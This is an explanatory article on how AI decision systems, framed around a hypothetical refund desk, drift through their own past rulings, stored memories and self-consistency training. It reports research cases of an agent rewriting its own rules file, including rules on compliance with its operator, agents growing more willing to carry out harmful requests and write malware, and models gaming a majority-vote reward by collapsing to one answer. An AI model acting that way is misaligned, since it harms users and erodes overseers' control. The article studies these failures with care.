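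The effect usually doesn't grow between 5 and 50 verdicts, whatever its direction, but there are exceptions. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, the probability of "yes" rose by a further 4 points between those lengths after mostly negative histories and by a further 13 points after mostly positive ones.

Another test put five negative verdicts at the beginning, at the end or throughout a conversation of 50 verdicts, with the rest evenly split. Two small models shifted by 36 to 39 points wherever the five appeared. The five may have contributed very little, because 50 evenly split verdicts shifted the same two models by 30 and 45 points on the same task. With 50 trivia questions in place of the verdicts, the shifts were only 5 and 18 points, so much of the effect seems to come from having made earlier judgments, whatever the verdicts were.

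Dongre and colleagues observed the levelling-off in conversations that the models generated themselves. In one task, a model kept rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while new instructions pushed it to be chattier and add anecdotes. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. Restating the customer's goal partway through raised the models' average ratings for sticking to it from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 on a five-point scale. Reminders didn't improve every measure, since the larger Llama model settled slightly further from the reference model with them than without them.

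Noise alone can give the fitted line a negative slope. Readings that vary randomly around a constant level, each independent of the last, give a slope of −1, and the measured slopes were −1.05 for the larger Llama model and −1.43 for the smaller one. The result shows that the gap stayed roughly level for a few turns, but not that anything would counteract a slow shift over hundreds of rulings.

Behaviour can persist from one turn to the next without drifting. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) modelled conversations as Markov chains, in which the chance of each state depends only on the state before it, and found that behaviour tends to persist in three model families and six datasets. Suppose a desk repeats its last ruling 80% of the time, whether that ruling was an approval or a denial. It will produce long runs of both, but its approval rate over a year will be close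 to 50%.

### Earlier verdicts on the same case

A desk's model also sees its own earlier rulings when a guest appeals or when staff ask it to recheck decisions on file. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by having them score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave its attempt number and a previous score. The researchers had picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

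Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 0.71 points and 22 percentage points. In a further test of GPT-4.1 on one text, a previous score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. The model may have been reacting to being told that the text had failed before, or to the attempt number, which the researchers added at the same time.

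The paper's test on industry data is closer to the work of a refund desk. An older model had sorted 441 marketing campaign messages into three compliance categories and got 222 wrong, judged against answers established by humans. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it judged the messages without seeing the old labels, but only 11.3% when the prompt included them. If a refund desk's model behaves the same way, it will find about half as many of its own mistakes when it can see its earlier decisions.

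An auditor could easily overestimate the influence of precedent from the same data. GPT-4.1 repeated the old model's wrong label 81.5% of the time when it saw that label, but it also gave the same wrong label 65.8% of the time when it had not seen it, presumably because the same messages mislead both models. The record accounts for only the difference of about 16 percentage points.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also attached wrong labels to the 219 messages that the old model had labeled correctly, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With a warning to disregard the earlier record, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw a wrong label. But on a scoring task with a single text, the same warning didn't reduce the shift, and asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step increased it from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Leaving the old verdict out of the prompt is safer when the workflow permits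 it.

Marking a recorded decision as wrong may not fully remove its influence either. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a failed solution to read before they attempted a problem in maths, science, coding or puzzle-solving. They chose problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes didn't, so the problems roughly resemble close calls. Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20%, and smaller models lost the most. GPT-5 lost at most about six points on any of four sets of competition problems after reading one failed solution. Accuracy still dropped on most tasks when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. In a number puzzle, attempts made after reading a failed solution were also closer to it in structure than attempts made without it. An old refund ruling that is marked "overturned" but left in the file may therefore still influence later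 rulings, although no one has tested this with refund rulings.

### Influence and accumulation

Nearly all of these experiments, including the one by Yao and colleagues, are open-loop tests, in which the researchers supply the past rulings and observe the model's next one. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew the previous scores at random, and Posner and Saran used real judgments by an international court. In the main part of the twelve-model experiment, the researcher wrote verdicts that looked like the model's own.

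An open-loop test can show that past rulings influence the next one, but it can't show whether that influence builds up over time. The 39.1-point label effect is the difference between showing the model three denials and showing it three approvals, and a working desk may rarely retrieve either set. If its stored rulings on a kind of request are evenly split, three picked at random will all agree only one time in four. More importantly, the experiment stops after one ruling. At a working desk, that ruling would enter the store and might tip the next search toward approval, or a run of approvals might be followed by a denial that restores the balance. To find out whether rulings drift, researchers need a closed-loop test, in which the system's own rulings enter the store or the training data and shape its later ones.

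In a small closed-loop test within the twelve-model experiment, three small models each judged 21 items in a single conversation, with their own answers left in place. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. The bad items would have earned a "no" in any case, so this rise is not evidence of a runaway loop. When the researcher alternated good and bad items, the answers differed from those in fresh conversations by about 12 points on average, with no detectable trend from the first item to the last. A model's own history therefore shifted its verdicts in this test, but the shift did not grow. However, 21 items is a very short run for a desk that handles 50 requests a day.

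Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, became less accurate from round to round as it revised its own answers to the same problems. Taking a majority vote over separate attempts steadily improved accuracy. The researchers chose this model because failed solutions harmed it more than they harmed most models. Each loop concerned one problem rather than a stream of different cases.

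Models that carry out long chains of simple steps show a similar pattern. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes how a model that sees its own past errors makes more of them, and calls this self-conditioning. Performance improved significantly when the model saw only its most recent steps. A refund desk could likewise remove its own rulings from the store after a few weeks, but it would lose whatever consistency they provided.

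According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same research found that larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but that the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. With recorded rulings, by contrast, the largest Claude and GPT models showed no detectable copying, and reasoning reduced DeepSeek's label effect by only about a third. Reasoning probably helped less with rulings partly because a model can check a sum by doing it again, but has no independent answer to check against when it reconsiders whether ten minutes of hot water is a minor inconvenience.

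## Agents that store and reuse their own experience

Several research groups have run closed-loop tests on agents for hundreds or thousands of tasks, far longer than the conversations described so far. Most of these tasks have right answers, so researchers can easily see whether an agent improves or gets worse. It is harder to know how the results carry over to a refund desk, where there is seldom feedback on whether a ruling was right.

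### How an experience enters the store

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied an agent that answers clinicians' questions about hospital records by writing short programs. Software converts each new question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists, and finds the four stored questions with the closest lists. The model reads those four questions and their programs, then writes a program for the new question. Afterwards, a storage rule determines whether the new question and program are saved.

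Each stored question and program is a raw record of what the agent did. Many agents also store lessons, which a model writes after reading several records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, express the relationship as:

$$s = \phi(H), \qquad H \subseteq M$$

Here *M* is the store of raw records, *H* is the handful the model reads, φ is the step in which it summarises them, and *s* is the resulting lesson.

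One such lesson is the refund desk's note, described earlier, to approve any hot-water complaint that arrives on the first day. A bad lesson can affect every request that fits its wording, whereas a bad record mostly affects requests that resemble it.

### Storing everything

Xiong and colleagues tested different storage rules on the hospital agent, an agent that plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and an agent that identifies attacks in the network traffic of internet-connected devices. Each agent started with 100 to 180 records and then did between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

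| What the agent added to its store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only results that matched the answer key | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every result to the store made the hospital and driving agents perform worse than adding nothing, and made almost no difference to the network agent. Adding only correct results more than doubled the hospital agent's accuracy, so a growing store is not harmful in itself. Over the run, the agents that stored everything did not improve or got worse, while those with the strictest rule for adding results kept improving.

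The answer key stood in for a careful human reviewer, whom a refund desk would have to pay. A desk that used a language model to screen its rulings would be closer to the third row, where the hospital agent improved a lot but the driving agent did worse than with no additions.

Xiong and colleagues attribute both the gains and the losses to what they call experience-following, where the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. They saw the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks tend to have similar right answers. But when close matches were available, the driving agent did well with a clean store and much worse with one filled carelessly, which is what copying would produce.

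### Whether errors breed errors

Many things change as a store grows, so Xiong and colleagues ran a control with the driving agent. For each task, the control retrieved the same stored situation as the original version did, but showed the model the correct path instead of the one the agent had planned. Any difference in success must therefore come from errors in the stored paths.

Under every storage rule, the agent at first did worse with its own stored paths than with the correct ones. This gap widened over the run when the agent stored every result or when a language model screened the results. Under the strictest rule the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own stored paths.

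The widening gap is good evidence that an agent's own records can do growing harm in a closed loop, but it doesn't show that errors multiply. The driving agent began with 180 correct records, and the store that kept everything ended with more than 2,100, so the search returned the agent's own paths more and more often. That alone would widen the gap, even if the agent's latest paths were no worse than its first.

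A simple calculation separates the two effects. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *c* after reading a correct record and *e* after reading a faulty one. If a share *g*<sub>k</sub> of the records in one generation is correct, the share in the next is:

$$g_{k+1} = e + (c - e)\,g_k$$

With invented values of 50% for *c* and 30% for *e*, an agent that starts with correct records succeeds half the time. Once it reads its own records instead, its success rate falls to 40%, then 38%, and settles at 37.5%. Most of that drop comes from the initial switch to its own records. With values of 90% and 10%, the success rate falls from 90% to 82%, then 76%, and eventually settles at 50%, and most of the drop comes from errors passing from record to record. The difference *c* − *e* acts like the feedback weight in the urn models, with correct and faulty records in place of approve and deny decisions.

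Xiong and colleagues' results could fit either pattern. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know where each record came from, so that they could compare records one step away from a correct original with records ten steps away. Designers of older case-based systems had already proposed recording this provenance.

Task order seems to have mattered little to average performance. Xiong and colleagues sorted the hospital and driving tasks into three groups and presented one group at a time, and overall success generally stayed close to its level in the usual order. However, they used the strictest storage rule in this test, and an agent that stored its mistakes might depend more on which tasks came first.

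### Deleting records

An agent can also remove bad records after storing them. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records that the agent rarely retrieved, and records that had preceded poor results on later tasks. When results were judged against the answer key, the second method raised the hospital agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. With both methods, the hospital agent scored 42.9% with 248 records, down from 1,012.

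When a language model served as the judge, deleting records based on their later results lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1%. The judge apparently removed useful records along with bad ones. The same model had also decided what to store, so its mistakes affected both storage and deletion.

In the later version of the paper, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) emphasise that some records look correct but make poor or even misleading examples. At a refund desk, an approval might be right only because the guest was travelling with a newborn, and so be a bad guide to most other requests. They recommend using evaluations of later tasks to label the quality of stored records, which avoids the need for separate labelling.

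This works only if the evaluations are independent of the records, so a desk could not label its past rulings by whether its later rulings agree with them.

### How an error can outlive its lesson

Suppose a manager deletes the lesson about first-day hot-water complaints because it ignores how serious the fault is. The forty approvals the agent made while following that lesson remain in the store as raw records. When the agent next summarises its experience, it finds that it approved nearly every first-day complaint, and it may well write the same lesson again.

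Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. A faulty lesson influences what the agent does, the agent's actions become records, and a model turns those records into a new faulty lesson. They distinguish this from error propagation, in which the agent retrieves and reuses the faulty item itself. Deleting a lesson doesn't remove the records made under it or any lessons already drawn from those records. Given the earlier results on contextual drag, labelling the forty approvals as mistakes might not be enough either.

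Their alternative is to store only raw records. For each new task, the agent either reads some old records directly or uses them to write guidance that it discards afterwards. The records can still pass on errors, but the agent keeps no lesson that could influence hundreds of later tasks.

Wang and colleagues compared this design with agents that stored raw records, lessons or both. They used three open models and three sets of text-based tasks, covering household chores, online shopping and elementary science. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After every round, the researchers froze its store and tested the agent on separate tasks.

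After the tenth round, agents that discarded their guidance succeeded on 59.9% of the test tasks on average. Agents with only raw records reached 53.5%, those with only lessons 49.0%, and those with both 49.3%. A standard agent without memory averaged about 41%, so even agents with stored lessons usually did better than those without memory. The exceptions involved Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the three models. With both records and lessons, it succeeded on 7.2% of the science tasks, compared with 9.4% without memory.

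A further comparison changed only whether the agent kept its guidance or discarded it.

| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance worked better in all four cases, and the difference was by far the largest for Llama 4 Scout on chores. That model scored 29.3% on chores without memory, so keeping the guidance cancelled the whole benefit of experience. The stronger Qwen model lost much less from keeping it.

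These agents didn't all get steadily worse over the ten rounds. Llama's scores with both kinds of memory fell in the later rounds, most clearly on science, while Qwen's scores with stored lessons moved up and down on shopping. The experiments are better evidence that storing lessons hurts performance than that the harm keeps growing.

Some of that harm also occurs when errors are not reproduced. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen an agent's lessons, then gave the approved ones to an agent that otherwise discarded its guidance. Its success on shopping tasks fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The lessons never changed during the test, so errors could not have passed from one to the next. General advice may have distracted the model from guidance written for the specific task.

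### What the ancestry of lessons shows

Wang and colleagues also tested directly whether bad lessons lead to more bad lessons. They flagged a lesson if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that did not. They then traced which lessons came from records of agents using a flagged lesson. In most of the six settings they checked, these lessons were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama 4 Scout on chores.

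The researchers warn that these associations do not prove that faulty lessons cause more faulty lessons, let alone that the errors amplify. A lesson about difficult chores is retrieved during difficult chores, so it will look harmful even if it is good advice, and its descendants will look harmful for the same reason. The paper also doesn't give the number of lessons in each group, so even the 55-point difference could be based on only a few lessons.

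They describe a single round of reproduction as a product of three chances:

$$P(\text{faulty lesson from a faulty ancestor enters the store}) = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

*q* is the chance that the records the model reads include one made under a faulty lesson, α is the chance that the model then writes a faulty lesson, and η is the chance that the agent stores it. If these were 50%, 40% and 50%, one new lesson in ten would be faulty, written after the model read such a record, and stored. A desk could lower *q* by excluding records made under a withdrawn lesson, or lower η by screening new lessons.

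Faulty lessons multiply only if each one causes, on average, more than one new faulty lesson before someone removes it. If the average is below one, they eventually die out. Nobody has measured this average, and none of the numbers above is a growth rate.

### Lost competence and changed standards

An agent that plans worse paths or fails at more chores has become less competent, but its standards for a good path or a finished chore may not have changed. A refund desk could get worse in the same way by copying an old mistake in counting the days since check-in. Its approval rate would change even though it still applied the same rule.

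The rate would also change if the desk started counting ten minutes of hot water as a serious fault. An auditor can tell the two causes apart by asking the model for facts about each probe case, such as when the guest reported the problem, as well as for a ruling. If the model still gets the facts right but its rulings change, the desk's standard has probably changed.

Tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests come closer to measuring an agent's standards rather than its abilities, because an agent that starts to comply usually could have done so before. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents built up experience only from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. The researchers then measured how often the agents complied with harmful requests.

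In one set of tests, the agents built their stores beforehand and then stopped adding to them. Compliance rose for every model on all three safety tests. On 100 harmful requests for web-browsing agents, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. On household hazards, compliance rose by 3 to 12 percentage points.

The longer prompt alone might have caused the increase, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of about the same length. With those instructions, GPT-4o's compliance on the browsing test was 38%, close to its original 37%, so the content of the experience must have caused most of the increase. This control doesn't show that the agent's own experience matters more than anyone else's, since examples of harmless tasks written by a person might have had the same effect.

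Some of the change came from greater competence. Annotators examined cases in which an agent refused or failed without its stored experience but acted harmfully with it. In the household test, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the agent had learned the right output format from the stored examples, so it could finish tasks it used to fail, including harmful ones. Most of the remaining cases are better explained by a change in the agent's standard for which requests to carry out. The stored examples all showed an agent carrying out a request, and the agents became more inclined to carry out the next one.

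When Zhao and colleagues included refusals of harmful requests in GPT-4o's store, its compliance with such requests rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. Records of completed harmful tasks raised compliance further. Past decisions to act or refuse therefore seem to influence later ones, much as recorded approvals and denials do at a refund desk.

### Early rise and plateau

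Zhao and colleagues also let the agents keep adding to their stores, tested them at intervals, and described the result as compounding. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply early on and then levelled off, and no model returned to its original rate.

A simpler explanation for the early rise is that an agent set to retrieve three items per step goes from retrieving none to retrieving all three as soon as its store holds that many. This change could account for most of the rise without any feedback from one decision to the next. Results from the fixed stores, which received nothing new during testing, support this explanation. On the browsing test, GPT-4o's compliance rose by 13 points with a fixed store and 14 with a growing one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by 6 and 5 points respectively. The comparison is rough because the two designs stored experience differently, but it gives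 little sign that the closed loop added anything.

A longer run gives weak evidence of the opposite. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, an open model, for more than 800 steps on harmless web tasks. Its rate of unsafe behaviour on a set of 657 test cases rose from about 52% to just over 55%, a difference of about 20 cases in a single run of one model. Repeating the run several times would show whether the rise is real. If it is, it is the kind of slow drift that the urn models predict when the feedback weight is high or the store is already large.

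### A service agent that began to give refunds

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the closed-loop test most like a refund desk. The researchers simulated a customer service desk for 100 rounds. The open model Qwen2.5-72B played both the customers and the agent, and a simulated customer rated each reply. The agent's memory contained its past replies with their ratings, and the success rate of each type of action, such as explaining a policy or giving a refund. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on the same ten queries.

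The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when its rate of inappropriate decisions jumped. According to the logs, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues conclude that the agent then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

If a desk repeated past decisions in proportion to how often they appeared in its memory, a single case among more than fifty would barely change what it did. The success rates in the agent's memory may explain why one case had a larger effect here. If the agent had given few refunds before, one high rating could have made refunds look like the most successful action. A real desk that scored itself by guests' ratings would face the same problem, because guests like refunds and the hosts who pay for them don't give the ratings.

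The agent's own earlier rulings caused this drift, but they aren't precedent in the strict sense. The agent seems to have repeated the refund because it earned a high rating, not merely because it had given one before. The evidence comes from a single run with ten test queries. To check the explanation, the researchers could restart the simulation at round 50 several times, with and without that one refund in memory. If the jump occurred only with the refund in memory, that would confirm the cause identified from the logs.

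For their larger, open-loop test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with memories of three past successes and three past failures. They gave the cases to seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models chose an action that had succeeded before but harmed the user or the company. Without the memories, no model chose such an action. Telling the models to treat the memories as references and decide independently lowered the rate to 51.4%.

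They also tested a coding agent on lessons it had written itself. After three rounds of ordinary programming problems, its refusal rate for requests to write malicious software fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The prompt with the lessons was longer and encouraged the agent to use them. The researchers did not test a prompt with other text of the same length, so some of the fall may come from the prompt's length or wording. They compared only the start and the end, so the test doesn't show whether each round added to the change.

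### Biased feedback

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined whether an agent's own answers make it less safe over three rounds. They tested nine models on 108 advice questions on subjects such as health and finance, and on 83 tasks using tools such as email. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the agents' initial memories, mixing accurate and misleading entries, and people reviewed them. After each round, the agent's answer was added to its memory. In half of the tests, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers.

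The table gives the average share of unsafe answers across the nine models.

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Advice, biased feedback | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Tool tasks, no feedback | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Tool tasks, biased feedback | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

The high rates in the first round show how strongly misleading entries can affect a model, but they can't be drift, because the agents had not yet stored anything of their own. On the advice questions, storing answers without feedback produced no increase.

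On the tool tasks without feedback, unsafe behavior rose steadily across rounds, evidently because the later tasks were harder to handle safely. When Xie and colleagues ran two of the models on the same tasks with no memory, their rates of unsafe behavior also rose by about 11 points from the first round to the third. Without that control, the rise would have looked like an effect of accumulated experience.

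Comparing the same round with and without feedback avoids this problem. By round 3, biased feedback had raised unsafe answers by about 10 points on advice and 6 on tool tasks. As in the service simulation, the clearest change came when someone rewarded the wrong answers. Neither test shows an agent drifting merely because it reread its own decisions. But three rounds are too few to rule that out, and rates above 75% leave little room for an increase.

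### An agent that edited its own rules

The agent described earlier that edited its own rules file was called Hazel_OC and ran on OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents. It discovered the changes by comparing versions of the file. Jeong adds that it had also rewritten its rules on compliance, while the underlying model's weights never changed.

A rules file that an agent can edit could cause more drift than a store of past cases. A case affects the requests that resemble it, but a rule about when to follow instructions can affect everything the agent does, including how it next edits the file. An agent that gives itself more room to disagree with its operator might find the next change easier to justify.

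A single case shows that a deployed agent can make most of the changes to its own rules over a month, but not how often this happens. Jeong uses the case to introduce a proposal for a new field of research, and people are more likely to pass on a striking example than to report that an agent's file hardly changed. The case also covers only the text of the rules, which the agent may or may not have followed.

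A more systematic study of agents on the same platform found less cause for concern. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) monitored OpenClaw agents as they interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tentatively concluded that these interactions may not make the agents less safe. Several of these researchers had also worked on the service simulation, so they were unlikely to overlook a decline in safety.

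Hazel_OC's case would be fairly easy to investigate further. Because the model's weights stayed the same, researchers could run it on the same test cases with the first and last versions of the file to see whether its decisions had changed along with its rules. They could also start twenty copies from the original file and let each run for a month. If nearly all deleted "eager to please", the edit would reflect a leaning the model had from the start. If their files diverged, the early edits would probably have shaped the later ones.

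## Training a model on its own majority answers

A refund desk's software can put the same request to a model sixteen times and issue the more common ruling. This vote doesn't affect how the model decides later requests, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Self-consistency training takes the same kind of vote, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the majority answer more often. The model's past answers can then influence new rulings even if the desk keeps no case file or notes.

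Researchers are interested in training a model on its own majority answers mainly because answer keys are expensive. On mathematics problems, a model's most common answer is more likely to be right than a single attempt, so the majority answer can substitute for a missing key.

### The training loop

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version Self-Rewarded Training. Each round has five steps:

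1. The current model answers each problem in a small batch many times. In most of their experiments a batch held 16 problems, with 32 answers to each.
2. The software groups the answers by their final result and ignores the reasoning that led there.
3. The most common result becomes the label for that problem.
4. Every answer that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
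5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the weights, and the next round begins with the updated model.

In symbols, the reward for an answer *y* is:

$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}(y) = y_{\text{majority}}\right]$$

The algorithm then subtracts the average reward for that problem from each answer's reward, making answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose the desk's model approves the hot-water request in nine of sixteen samples. The average reward is 9/16, so after subtraction each approval gets about +0.44 and each denial about −0.56. If all sixteen samples agree, the difference is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from the request.

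Training with an answer key differs only in the third step, where the label comes from the key. When a model trains on its own majority answers, no part of the calculation uses the refund policy or the hot water.

### How far this resembles precedent

The method is close to precedent in the strict sense because the reward depends on what the model has already answered, whatever the merits of that answer. If nine samples approve a request for a bad reason, training still reinforces approval.

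But most of the samples are never rulings, since no guest receives them. The trained model also has no earlier case to compare with the current one, so it can't distinguish a precedent as a court would, for example because the earlier guest had a newborn and this one doesn't. The closest parallel to a court would be a desk where the model sends each guest the majority ruling and is trained on those rulings overnight.

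Developers can take the labels from the current model or from an older copy. Shafayat and colleagues' main method recomputes the labels every round, so after the first round they come from a model already trained on earlier labels. Cumulative drift requires this feedback. With frozen labels, the original model labels every request once, and training pulls toward those labels however much the model changes. Later answers can't alter the labels, but the system is bound to an older model's judgement.

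A developer can save the labels in either case, but deleting a bad one after training leaves its effect in the weights.

### From a small lead to near-certainty

An idealised example shows how quickly repeated voting can harden a preference. Suppose the model answers a request three times in each round, and training teaches it to give each answer exactly as often as that answer wins the vote. If *p* is the current chance of approval, the next round's chance is the formula for the desk that followed the majority of three stored cases:

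$$p_{\text{next}} = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

| Round | Chance of the leading answer |
|---|---|
| Start | 60% |
| 1 | 64.8% |
| 2 | 71.6% |
| 3 | 80.3% |
| 4 | 89.9% |

The same shift toward approval raises accuracy from 60% to about 90% if approval is the right answer, and lowers it from 40% to about 10% if approval is wrong.

Each round replaces the model's whole distribution of answers, so drift is much faster than in a growing store of cases. Even an answer that starts with a 52% to 48% lead reaches about 90% after eight rounds. Real training changes the model less per round but uses larger votes. In a vote of 33 samples, an answer with a 60% chance per sample wins about 88% of the time.

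If half of the desk's requests start at 60% approval and the other half at 40%, four rounds move the first group to 90% and the second to 10%, so the signed drift is zero while the absolute drift is 30 points. The desk's rulings become more consistent, but its close calls become hard to find. Asking the model repeatedly about the hot water used to show that it was undecided. After a few more rounds, it would give the same answer nearly every time, making a slight initial lean look like a settled rule.

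Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give a formal version of this result. They show that rewarding the majority drives a model toward its most common answer to a given prompt, which here means one problem or request. Writing *y*\* for that answer, π for its probability and η for the size of each training step, one step changes the logarithm of the probability by approximately:

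$$\Delta \ln \pi(y^*) \approx \eta\, \pi(y^*)\, \lVert \nabla \ln \pi(y^*) \rVert^2$$

None of the factors on the right can be negative, so the probability keeps rising. The published proof goes from there to a limit of 1 because the probability can't exceed 1. That step needs another argument, since a rising probability can also level off below 1. In the paper's setting, the squared term is at least (1 − π(*y*\*))², so the increases can't approach zero unless the probability approaches 1.

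The proof assumes small training steps and only a weak penalty for moving away from the original model. It also assumes that the sampled majority is always the model's most common answer. But if a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them 60% of the time, the other wins a three-sample vote 35% of the time.

The strongest assumption in the formal result is that the model has separate parameters for every answer to every prompt, so training on one problem can't affect another. Real language models use the same parameters for all prompts and answers. Experiments suggest that this sharing can make the outcome much worse or much better than in the formal result.

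### How training collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on three sets of competition problems without an answer key. Its accuracy on problems it hadn't trained on roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the training sets, it did about as well as a copy trained on the true answers.

On the third and hardest set, called DAPO, accuracy rose at first, then began to fall after about 400 to 600 steps. The copy trained on true answers kept improving. Accuracy collapsed in a similar way on one of the easier sets when training ran for more than two passes through the data.

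During the collapse, the model's reward suddenly rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers read its outputs and found strings of nearly random text, each followed by the same final answer almost regardless of the problem. A model that always gives the same answer always matches its own majority answer, so it earns the highest possible reward.

Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, it can learn one habit that wins the majority vote on every problem, and it then loses the answers it used to get right. Sharpening the model's answers to each prompt separately wouldn't cause this loss. It would make the model more certain of its wrong majority answers but preserve the correct ones. The habit might be even easier to learn at a refund desk, where there may be only two possible answers and approving every request would earn full reward, but none of these experiments tested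 that.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from another model trained on its majority answers. The task is to find the sum of the numerator and denominator of a nested fraction. The model correctly simplifies the fraction to 109/33, adds these to get 142, and then writes 0 in the answer box. The accuracy of the majority labels rose briefly during such training and then dropped to near zero, although the model could still do the arithmetic on at least this problem.

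#### Slowing the loop

In Shafayat and colleagues' test, freezing the labels prevented the collapse, and the model did about as well as it did with recomputed labels. The frozen labels came from the same kind of vote and were also often wrong, so this is good evidence that recomputing labels from the model's new answers contributed to the collapse.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried a compromise in which a second copy of the model, the teacher, supplies the majority labels and slowly follows the model in training:

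$$\text{teacher}_k = \alpha\,\text{teacher}_{k-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{model}_k$$

They raised α from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher moved 1% of the way toward the current model at each early step and only 0.01% by the end. Training stayed stable in all their tests. When they never updated the teacher, its labels didn't improve, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the DAPO problems scored lower on all eight benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics, for example, it scored 88.4% instead of 94.0%.

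A slowly updated teacher delays the feedback but doesn't remove it, because the teacher eventually picks up whatever tendencies the model acquires. Stability over a few hundred steps is encouraging, but a desk that retrained its model every night for years would give those tendencies much more time to reach the teacher.

The same researchers also tried labelling each question with the majority answer to a reworded version of it. This worked on one training set, but the model still collapsed on DAPO. If a model gives the same answer whatever the question, its answers to the original and reworded versions will match, so rewording probably can't rule out this kind of collapse.

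Two simpler precautions also helped Shafayat and colleagues. Checking accuracy on a held-out 1% of the problems, for which they had the true answers, let them stop training near peak accuracy. Training on only the easiest third of the problems kept the model improving through three passes. Selecting the problems on which the model's answers already agreed most was enough, so this precaution needed no answer key. A refund desk that did the same would leave out its close calls, although training on the remaining requests could still change how it decides the close calls.

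### Preventing collapse and undoing it

A developer may notice a collapse only after it has happened. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, examine whether the same remedy works before and after. The remedy is exploration, meaning any addition to training that keeps the model's probability spread over several answers. In their mathematical model of training on one problem, they found three ranges for its strength:

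- With weak exploration, the model always ends up committed to one answer.
- With strong exploration, it always ends up spread over many answers, even if it had already collapsed.
- In between, a model that starts undecided can stay undecided, and a collapsed model stays collapsed.

For a majority reward with ten possible answers and groups of 16 samples, the middle range runs from 0.363 to 0.766 on their scale. Reversing a collapse therefore takes about twice the strength that would have prevented it. These figures assume that one answer leads and the others are equally likely. They also assume that the training software doesn't rescale rewards within each group, though many systems do.

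The gap depends on how many answers are possible. Hwang and Hwang derive exact limits for a simpler reward, the chance that a second sample agrees with the first. With *n* possible answers, where *n* is at least three, exploration that pulls the model toward giving every answer equally often has these boundaries:

$$c_{\text{prevent}} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad c_{\text{release}} = \frac{n}{4(n-1)}$$

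They are 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers, and 0.25 and 0.33 for a desk that chooses among four remedies, such as a full refund, a partial refund, a voucher and a denial.

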